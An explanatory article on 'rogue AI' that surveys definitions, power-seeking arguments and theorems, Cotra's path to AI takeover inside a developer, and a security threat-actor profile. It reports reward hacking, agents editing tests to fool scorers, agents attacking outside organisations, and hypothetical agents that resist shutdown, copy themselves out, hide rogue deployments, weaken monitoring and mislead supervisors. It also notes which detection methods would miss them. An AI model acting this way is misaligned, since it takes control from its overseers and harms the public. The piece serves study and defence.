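# Rogue AI and how it could act in cyberspace and the physical world

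## What people mean by rogue AI

Rogue AI is an informal term for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is no longer under the control of the people who run it and is doing things they never asked for. Researchers, governments and security companies all use this term or a similar one, but they disagree about what it covers. Some use it to mean a future machine that could kill much of humanity, while others include a badly configured chatbot that can open files it shouldn't. The same incident can therefore look like proof of rogue AI under one definition and be irrelevant under another.

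Most of the systems in dispute are agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards an objective using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, will read and edit files, run tests and try again, perhaps for hours. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Ordinary software then carries out the actions the text describes.

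Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than that. Much of the older writing about rogue AI concerns ASI, but an agent can act outside its operators' control without being either.

### What it takes to have a goal

In 1890 the psychologist William James gave a useful way to test whether a system has a goal, in a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. A system has a goal if it keeps steering towards an outcome when the obstacles change. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card for ever. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he changes his path and climbs it to reach her. The test requires no view about consciousness or desire, so engineers can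 run it on software.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model agent a text map of a maze and told it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the mazes, or swapping the start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and got through in every run. Fetching the key was an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

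When the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. So an agent can pursue the goal a person gave it quite reliably and still sometimes be drawn towards something else.

But behaviour alone is weak evidence of an agent's goals. An agent that fails may have the goal but lack the skill (this one made more mistakes as the mazes grew larger and more crowded), and a system with some other goal might behave well during a test because that serves its goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity, from which they could decode a rough map of the maze, but they concede that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can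 measure goal-directedness objectively because ascribing a goal only reports how well a formal model fits a system. That seems a fair objection to claims about what a machine "really" wants, but a weaker objection to using goals to predict behaviour. If "heading for that square" correctly predicts what the agent does after the walls move, the description is good enough for someone deciding whether to let the agent run.

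### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued more or less that if AI is a tool, it makes no sense to talk about its own goals. His essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, but has no reason to trick anybody into taking it. In his terms, a tool AI calculates which action would maximise some quantity and shows the answer to a person, while an agent AI does the same calculation and then executes the action. He wrote that describing a tool AI as "wanting" something was "a category error", and he thought tool AI should be the default picture of how AGI would work, since nearly all existing software already worked that way.

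A tool and an agent can do the same calculation and differ only in what happens to the answer. A fairly small piece of extra software can therefore turn a tool into an agent, and the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would keep adding it. One reason he gave is speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, so there is constant pressure to remove the supervisor. His other reason is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to gather and how long to spend on a problem. He also doubted that human approval was much of a safeguard, since people stop checking advice that is usually good.

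Gwern's side of this argument has proved the better forecast. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) described a shift within a single year from helpful chatbots to "autonomous, goal-driven agents". (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free security guidance.) Karnofsky's distinction is still useful for describing design choices, because the same language model can serve as a tool in one product and an agent in another. An agent plainly can have a goal in James's sense, but it is usually a goal that a person typed in, which leaves the question of how a goal could be the agent's own.

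### Four uses of the term

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a formal definition in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". The definition covers any system with that potential, whether a "genocidal" person builds it on purpose or it goes wrong by accident.

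*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, instead sorts catastrophic risks by their source: malicious use (an intentional cause), the AI race between companies and states (structural), organisational risks such as accidents and leaks (accidental), and rogue AIs (internal). It defines rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". The categories overlap slightly, because malicious use includes deliberately creating a rogue AI. The paper's example is ChaosGPT, an agent that an open-source project built on the language model GPT-4 and instructed to "destroy humanity". It collected material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but got no further.

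Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey chaired by Bengio, applies it to AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents this alongside the definition in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition requires the AI to have a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

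"No clear path" is a high bar. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the research group Apollo Research prefers three bands of severity: deviation (harm below the level of national consequences), bounded loss of control (severe damage that people can still contain, with difficulty) and strict loss of control (maximal and permanent damage). The paper quotes a policy practitioner who calls the concept "poorly defined to date". Even a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions technically counts as deviation.

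Loss of control also differs from misalignment, which is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system which robustly pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that a misaligned system can also remain under control as long as the safeguards around it are good enough.

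Security companies use "rogue" most broadly. Trend Micro, a cybersecurity firm, applies it to AI that acts "against the interests of their creators, users, or humanity in general". This includes AI that attackers install on other people's computers, AI that attackers subvert, and AI that misbehaves because of bad configuration or poor testing. It can even include a chatbot that invents facts. OWASP's list uses the term more narrowly. It has a separate entry for attackers who redirect an agent's goals, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe its "Rogue Agents" entry as a matter of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". But Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the same entry as agents "drifting or being compromised", which includes agents that attackers have subverted.

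| Use | What falls under it | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially rogue AI (Bengio) | Any autonomous system able to cause a catastrophe, by accident or by its builder's design, even if it has done no harm yet | Agents that can do only limited damage; systems that cannot act by themselves |
| Rogue AIs as one of four sources of catastrophe (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Systems whose goals run against human interests, for instance through a flawed objective or goals that drift | Catastrophes that begin with malicious people, competition or careless organisations |
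| Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Systems beyond anyone's control with no clear way back, whether they resist oversight or people gradually give it up | Incidents that operators can stop and repair |
| Rogue AI in the security trade (Trend Micro) | Attackers' AI on other people's machines; subverted systems; misconfigured or unreliable ones | Ordinary fraud and deepfakes by criminals |

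Suppose an agent of modest ability breaks into another company's server while doing its work, and its operators notice and switch it off the same afternoon. Trend Micro's accidental category would probably include this agent. It is not a potentially rogue AI by Bengio's definition, because it could not have caused a catastrophe. The incident is also not a loss of control, because the operators regained control. Whether the agent is a rogue AI as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term depends on what goal it was pursuing.

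### Three senses of "goals of its own"

Bengio offers a second definition, of an entity that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals", and adds that these may be subgoals of goals that humans provided. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the goals a designer sets for a system from the new ones it develops while pursuing them, but new goals also differ in where they come from and how long they last. For example, if an operator asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent uses a password that nobody permitted it to use, its behavior could have three different explanations.

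The agent may be using forbidden means to complete an assigned task. The operator wanted the tests to pass, the password helped, and the agent's only goal of its own was to get in as a step toward that. Reward hacking, which is earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, mostly belongs in this category too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and set its own on fire, but scored higher than anyone who simply finished the race. The researchers did not want this behavior, but they had chosen the score that rewarded it. An assigned task can also lead to large-scale harm. Bengio imagines an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce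 the human population.

Or the agent may have picked up an aim from training or from other agents. Perhaps gaining access accompanied success so often during training that the agent now seeks access even when the task doesn't require it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the general phenomenon goal drift. They call the particular mechanism intrinsification, in which a system comes to pursue a means for its own sake, and they admit that this is the most speculative part of their account. The useless key in the maze may be a very small example, though the experiment does not show why the agent pursued it. Agents that work in groups also read one another's messages, so one agent's project can become another's.

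The remaining possibility is that the agent has an aim it keeps across tasks. The password would then serve a purpose the agent would also pursue for a different user on a different job. The aim could be stored in the model itself, in which case every copy would have it, or in notes the agent keeps between sessions. In Bengio's extreme case, which he considers the most dangerous, the system's main goal is to survive and reproduce.

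James's method suggests how to tell these apart, at least in principle. Testers could offer the agent an easy, permitted route to the same result. If it takes that route and leaves the password alone, the problem was only one of means. They could also cancel the task to see whether the agent carries on, and give a fresh copy an unrelated job to see whether the same behaviour returns. These tests have the same weakness that Arghal and colleagues identified, since a system might act differently when it is being tested. Still, they show that an agent can use forbidden means without having a lasting aim. This distinction applies directly to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under test attacked real organisations.

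### A working definition

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control, towards ends they did not authorise. These ends can be intermediate, such as gaining access to someone else's server, so all three senses above can qualify. This definition is wider than Bengio's because it sets no minimum level of harm and includes temporary loss of control. It is narrower than Trend Micro's because it excludes misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do intentional harm, and hijacking, where an outsider redirects someone else's AI system to their own ends. A wrong answer or a careless setting does not make a system rogue unless the system then starts pursuing ends its operators did not authorise.

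Rogue AI and loss of control can also occur separately. If operators shut down a rogue agent within the hour, there is no lasting loss of control. A society could also lose control by handing its decisions to AI systems that follow instructions, even if none of them went rogue.

People who accept roughly this definition differ over what it describes. Some expect a struggle for power, because money, access and staying switched on would help a capable AI achieve almost any goal. Others see a new kind of security threat, an intruder that defenders must detect and contain whatever its goal. A third group thinks "rogue" is the wrong word, since it blames the machine for the failures of the people who built it, gave it access and did not watch it closely enough.

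## The view that capable AI will seek power

The best-known argument for expecting rogue AI rests on very few assumptions about what the AI will want. If money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, a capable enough system should try to secure them and to get around anyone who stands in its way. The system needs enough ability to plan and a goal that conflicts at some point with what people want. It doesn't have to be conscious, and nobody has to make it hostile.

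### Instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded it in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher Dmitri Gallow sets out its two parts in *Instrumental Divergence* before criticising them. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an AI, however intelligent it is, could want only to make paperclips or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of final goals call for the same few means, which Bostrom lists as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

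An AI might have the single goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. It would calculate more digits with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. So it would have a reason to collect hardware, prevent a shutdown and protect its goal, although its designers asked for none of this. People would matter to it only as possible threats and as a source of materials. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, remarked that such an AI would neither hate nor love people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

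Bostrom concluded that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential future. Gallow points out that Bostrom hedged most of his claims and never set out the argument carefully. Yudkowsky was much less guarded, writing in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.

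*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes power-seeking by AI from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with more intelligence than they had.

### How a system could end up with the wrong goal

No company would train an AI to have calculating digits of pi as its only goal, but people who hold this view have several explanations of how a system trained for a useful goal could come to pursue a harmful one.

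Bengio compares AI systems to corporations. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods and services without doing harm, but that is difficult to enforce directly, so it tells them to maximise profit while obeying the law, which is easier to measure. Corporations then look for loopholes. Some pollute because the fine is smaller than the profit, and some lobby to change the laws. An AI trained on a measurable stand-in for what its designers want could behave similarly. Bengio thinks even a small difference between the stand-in and what the designers want could do great damage if the system were far more powerful than the people around it.

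In the extreme case, which researchers call wireheading, the system gets control of its own reward. The word comes from experiments in which animals kept pressing a lever that sent a pleasurable current into their brains, instead of eating or drinking. Such an AI would have a reason to stop anyone from taking the reward away, and might stop pursuing its original task. Bengio also expects competition to increase the danger, because armies and companies may find that systems with more autonomy are more effective.

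Researchers have seen small versions of these problems in simple systems. Thorstad (2026) collects several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, though he doubts they prove much. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. The fault there was in the reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek the keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

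The intrinsification that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could lead to a similar result more slowly, with money or access in place of the keys. In any of these cases the developers might not notice, because an advanced system is hard to interpret and one that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by saying so.

### Three goals in four

An agent's final goal might matter less than one would expect. Suppose that shutting an agent down leads to outcome A, while leaving it on lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so let the value it places on each outcome be an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the agent's favourite. Three of the four require the agent to stay on, so staying on is best for three goals in four. With n outcomes that require staying on, the share is n/(n +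 1), or 99% when n is 99.

The agent doesn't value survival for its own sake in any of these cases. It is as likely to prefer shutdown (A) to B as B to shutdown, and the same is true for C and D. It usually rejects shutdown because it chooses shutdown only if it prefers it to all three alternatives. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where an agent can take today's prize and stop, or wait for a later one.

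Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem, which they published in its final form in 2021. They model the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less if the discount rate γ is below 1. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

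POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being there (which the agent can't influence), and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example above, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever A is worth. A state from which it can pick B, C or D and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three draws.

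Unlike the example, the theorem doesn't rely on random draws. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. Say an agent values shutting down (A) at 10 and the three outcomes that require staying on (B, C and D) at 3, 2 and 1, so it would rather shut down. Of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, six give the 10 to A and 18 give it to an outcome that requires staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean most of these rearrangements.

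Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of states, and the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after the other (relabelling the states makes the smaller set fit inside the larger). Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards across states favour the action with more options. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, this usually means avoiding shutdown, which researchers often model as a state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, most possible scoring rules make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the real one.

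Some AI researchers had argued that worries about power-seeking project human ambitions on to machines. The theorem is a good answer, because the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and needs no human-like drives. But it assumes an optimal policy, a finite world the agent can fully observe, and equal weight for every rearrangement of the rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function". They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they give an example where seeking power is a detour for most goals.

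Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can point the decision-maker at a different goal. Many different goals may be compatible with the same training, and Krakovna and Kramar argue in a 2023 result, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), that an agent which learns one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. If he is right, theorems about agents that maximise reward describe present systems only loosely.

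### Carlsmith's six premises

A tendency to seek power across possible goals does not establish how likely disaster is. Carlsmith, who worked at the research funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that probability by splitting the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. The premises concern AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, or subjective probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true.

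| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
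| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

He asks readers to treat these numbers as very rough. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Splitting an argument into more steps can lower the overall probability, since people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. In the other direction, he notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which could bias his estimate upward.

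The list is probably more useful for showing where people disagree than for its total. Carlsmith invites readers with different expectations about AI progress to substitute their own figure for the first premise. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first two premises certain would set both to 100% and get a total just under 10%. Someone who changes only the third premise, to 4%, would get about 0.5%.

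The later premises leave room for people to notice problems and fix them. Carlsmith thinks smaller failures may well come first, such as AI systems that steal money or manipulate people on a large scale, and that recalls, new laws and international agreements could follow. He points out that the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But these corrections could fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. They could also fail if safety was expensive and cautious developers lost out to reckless ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years because they did not yet expect to get away with misbehaving.

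### Wanting power badly enough

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe conflates several claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The third claim is much stronger than the others, and a prediction of catastrophe requires it. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

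Gallow makes a similar point about effort. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use nation-states as an example. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

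Gallow reports a reply he has heard in conversation, that a superintelligence could get power so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires, and the orthogonality thesis is supposed to rule out such assumptions. This is a good point, but scruples are desires too, and orthogonality gives no reason to expect those either. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of values he already has, and the dispute is about whether an AI system would have similar values.

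Gallow also checks how far the argument gets if one grants its premise that the AI's desires are random. For any two actions, he proves, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more actions some biases appear, and he finds three:

- *Less left to chance.* An action with a certain result may be wonderful or terrible from the agent's point of view, whereas an action with many possible results tends to average out. The certain action is therefore more often the best (and more often the worst). In one illustration, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.
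- *Keeping present desires.* Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose the first prize. It will keep them more than half the time.
- *Having more choices later.* This is the effect in the three-in-four example.

None of these is quite a drive for power. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play, even though this puts its survival at risk. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

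Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction. The bias towards keeping present desires is the most worrying, because an agent that protects its goals might not let anyone switch it off to change them. Tarsney (2025) takes a similar middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but suspects that the claim may not predict much, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked.

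### Goals that come from training

The three-in-four calculation assumes that all goals are equally likely, and the theorem counts every rearrangement of an agent's values equally. Thorstad objects that nobody trains an AI by randomly rearranging its values. He says that if he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, he would help her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one.

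Thorstad makes a similar argument about language models, which learn from text covering most of human knowledge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give people tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

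He also objects that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the earlier example, splitting shutdown into nine separate outcomes would make it the best choice for nine goals in twelve. If agents really would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent will do. In either case, the figure of three goals in four does not predict how real systems will behave.

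The case for worry can hold even if goals are not random. Carlsmith's third premise rests on developers selecting for good measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind it. Several objectives may fit the same behaviour, and the result by Krakovna and Kramar is about which of them an agent ends up with. GPT-4o's answer is also fairly weak evidence. It shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one in a conversation, but an agent hundreds of steps into a difficult task is in a different position. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that the known examples of goal misgeneralisation come mostly from very simple systems and involve nothing close to a catastrophe. How often training produces dangerous goals in capable agents is an empirical question that no theorem about all possible goals can answer.

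### The other AI systems

Bengio argues that once people know how to build superintelligent AI, somebody could build one whose goals leave out human wellbeing. One reply to his essay was that this isn't enough for a catastrophe, because by then people would have advanced AI systems of their own. The rogue system would have to defeat those too, not just people with the technology of 2023.

The person who raised this objection also suggested three possible answers to it. Nobody may be able to make very capable AI trustworthy, which would leave people without reliable AI defenders. Attack may also be easier than defence. For example, if destroying the world took a collective IQ of 200 and protecting it took 300, attackers would have a long head start. Or most developers may hold back out of caution while a few reckless ones go ahead. Someone else added that if AI starts to improve itself quickly,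 the world might have had little time to prepare for the first rogue system.

Carlsmith's fifth premise covers some of this. He gives it 40%, which leaves a considerable chance that people would contain even very damaging systems. But he notes that copies of a misaligned system might coordinate better than groups of people, and that misaligned systems with quite different objectives might cooperate against humans. More AI systems would help the defence only if they sided with their operators.

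### Cotra's path through an AI company

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complained that people who warn of catastrophe rarely explain, step by step, how present AI systems could come to threaten humanity. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had already warned of one possible step, that AI agents might sabotage safety work and create an unauthorised deployment inside their own developer.

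In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra described a full path that begins there. She had just helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and she was writing in a personal capacity. Her path runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that run without authorisation or oversight, and keep it hidden.
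2. They draw newer and more capable models into the group, try to make sure that those models serve the group's interests, and weaken the company's security and monitoring.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until the group controls its operations and the development of future AI.
4. By this time governments and armed forces may depend completely on these systems, which would allow the group to seize military power.

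This path avoids some of the difficulties in the older arguments. The agents would not need to escape and survive on other people's computers, because the company would keep supplying the hardware. They also would not need to be far more intelligent than people at the start, because later models would add to the group's abilities. This path also partly answers the objection about AI defenders, because the agents would try to recruit the newer models and disable the monitoring before anyone could use either against them.

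As the technology newsletter Platformer reported, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness over the previous six months, not estimating the probability of takeover. At the start of that period, cheating typically meant that a single agent might edit a test or find an answer file. She thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment. She also expected that agents would "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

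Her evidence supports the beginning of the path much better than the end. The agents in the incident were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra herself says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or plan for the long term. Nobody knows whether that kind of cheating would develop into a lasting effort to stay hidden, and one large jump doesn't establish a trend. The third step also depends on people continuing to hand work to agents they can't properly check.

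But Cotra's argument assumes much less than Bostrom's did. Agents that want good scores, cooperate with one another and can reach the systems that check their work could have a reason to interfere with those systems, even without random goals or a desire for power for its own sake. Cotra isn't sure that people will get another warning as clear as this one before it is too late, because future agents could hide their actions better and AI companies could play down what they find.

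## The view that rogue AI is a new kind of security threat

When network defenders first notice an intruder, they rarely know what it wants. They find out which machines it has reached and what it can do from there, and try to shut it out. Some security specialists would treat an uncontrolled AI system the same way. It might be seeking power or a good test score, but in the first hours its goal matters less than what it can do and whether anyone can stop it.

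In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued to American defence planners that a powerful rogue AI could become "a novel class of threat actor". (A threat actor is whoever is behind an attack.) They see a blind spot in defence planning, which assumes that attackers are people, whether or not those people work for a state. A rogue AI could have the speed and reach of software and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Deterrence works only if an attacker expects to get caught and has something to lose.

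### A profile of the attacker

In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Sarah Bollinger and four colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried to work out what defenders should look for. They drew on interviews with 14 specialists, mostly in security and investigation, and believe their paper contains the first formal threat-actor profile of a rogue AI.

The profile uses the Diamond Model, a standard framework that describes an attack in terms of its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. Analysts can fill in the parts they observe and leave the rest blank, which is useful when nobody can question the attacker.

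In one hypothetical scenario, a power-seeking agent at the AI company that developed it is due for an evaluation that could lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks it obtains extra computing power and copies itself to outside machines. When researchers notice and try to isolate it, several copies are already running elsewhere.

The other case is institutional compromise, in which the AI system doesn't escape. A defence ministry gives an AI system control of military supplies. The system pursues its efficiency targets, reroutes supplies on its own judgement and gives its supervisors plausible explanations. Six months later the ministry can't easily override it, and units at the front run short of supplies during the fighting.

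| | Power-seeking agent | Institutional compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An escaped agent, possibly with many copies | A system that the institution installed itself |
| Capability | Programming, planning and persuasion, all of which could improve with more computing power | Wide authority over decisions, and convincing reasons for them |
| Infrastructure | Outside computers, accounts and money, which it has to obtain | The institution's own systems |
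| Victim | The developer, then cloud companies and the public | The institution, then everyone who depends on it |
| Feasibility in June 2026 | Requires abilities that no system had fully demonstrated | Requires no new abilities |

The team admits that calling an AI system a threat actor risks making it sound human. "AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do", they write, and phrases such as "evading detection" may not match what the software is doing. They cite a comparison with researchers in the 1970s who credited apes with more language than the evidence supported. They keep the vocabulary because security analysts already use it, and say they aren't claiming anything about the nature of machines.

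The profile of the power-seeking agent partly relies on a theory of what such systems will pursue, even though the framework is supposed to work without one. Under "intent", the profile describes the agent as having developed self-preservation as a subgoal of its other goals, which comes straight from the argument about instrumental goals. A defender who expects a rogue AI to collect computers and money is also relying on such a theory.

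### What it would need and what it would leave behind

Besides its model and tools, an agent needs memory and needs computers to run on. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger's team that running a leading model takes at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, and that some designs need 72 or more. Weaker models can run on a home computer, but a software engineer said the ones that run on machines costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart".

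An escaped agent could avoid the hardware problem by running on an ordinary laptop and sending each step over the internet to a company that hosts a leading model. The team estimates that a very active agent might spend around $75 a day this way, so money wouldn't be much of an obstacle, and the agent might not pay at all.

Only a few companies host leading models, however, so the agent's traffic would have to pass through one of them. The cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But many legitimate programs send the same kind of traffic, and the most useful records belong to the hosting companies. If an agent ran an openly available model on its own hardware, outsiders would have almost nothing to find.

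The team also asked three experts how an AI system acting alone might behave differently from a person using AI. They had little confidence that timing would distinguish the two. One agent had worked on a public code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but an agent could also work only during office hours. Individual steps in an attack would probably look much the same in both cases. The attack as a whole might differ, because human criminals often buy stolen passwords and tools from one another, and an agent might not need to.

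The experts thought the results of an attack would be more revealing. Human attackers tend to do the minimum to save effort, whereas an agent might alter an entire program when changing one function would do. It might also use the skill of a state's best hackers on a trivial target. But these are predictions, and none of the three had seen such an attack. Security teams don't normally record whether an attack involved AI, so there is little data to check the predictions against. Another interviewee, a security engineer, recalled years of trying to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that".

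### Where the comparison with human attackers fails

Analysts usually know something about what a human attacker wants. If they discover a new group of Russian-backed hackers, for example, they can draw on decades of writing about Russia to infer what it might want. One investigator told Bollinger's team that analysts would have no such context for a rogue AI, and compared its arrival to an alien invasion. The team's example is an agent that tried to get its code accepted by a software project and, when a developer rejected the code, published an attack on the developer. The attack made some sense as a step towards the agent's goal, but few analysts would have been looking for it.

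Investigators also trace human attackers through their associates and communications. An AI agent has neither. It can be traced to the company that trained it and whoever deployed it, but that trail would fade as the agent moved to computers of its own. This makes attribution, or working out who or what carried out an attack, harder. Strange behaviour might come from a misaligned system, a hijacked one, normal software in unusual conditions, or a publicity stunt by an AI company.

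A rogue AI might also act faster than human attackers, whose campaigns usually take weeks or months and leave evidence as they go. It might gather what it needs in hours, before investigators have finished collecting the first records.

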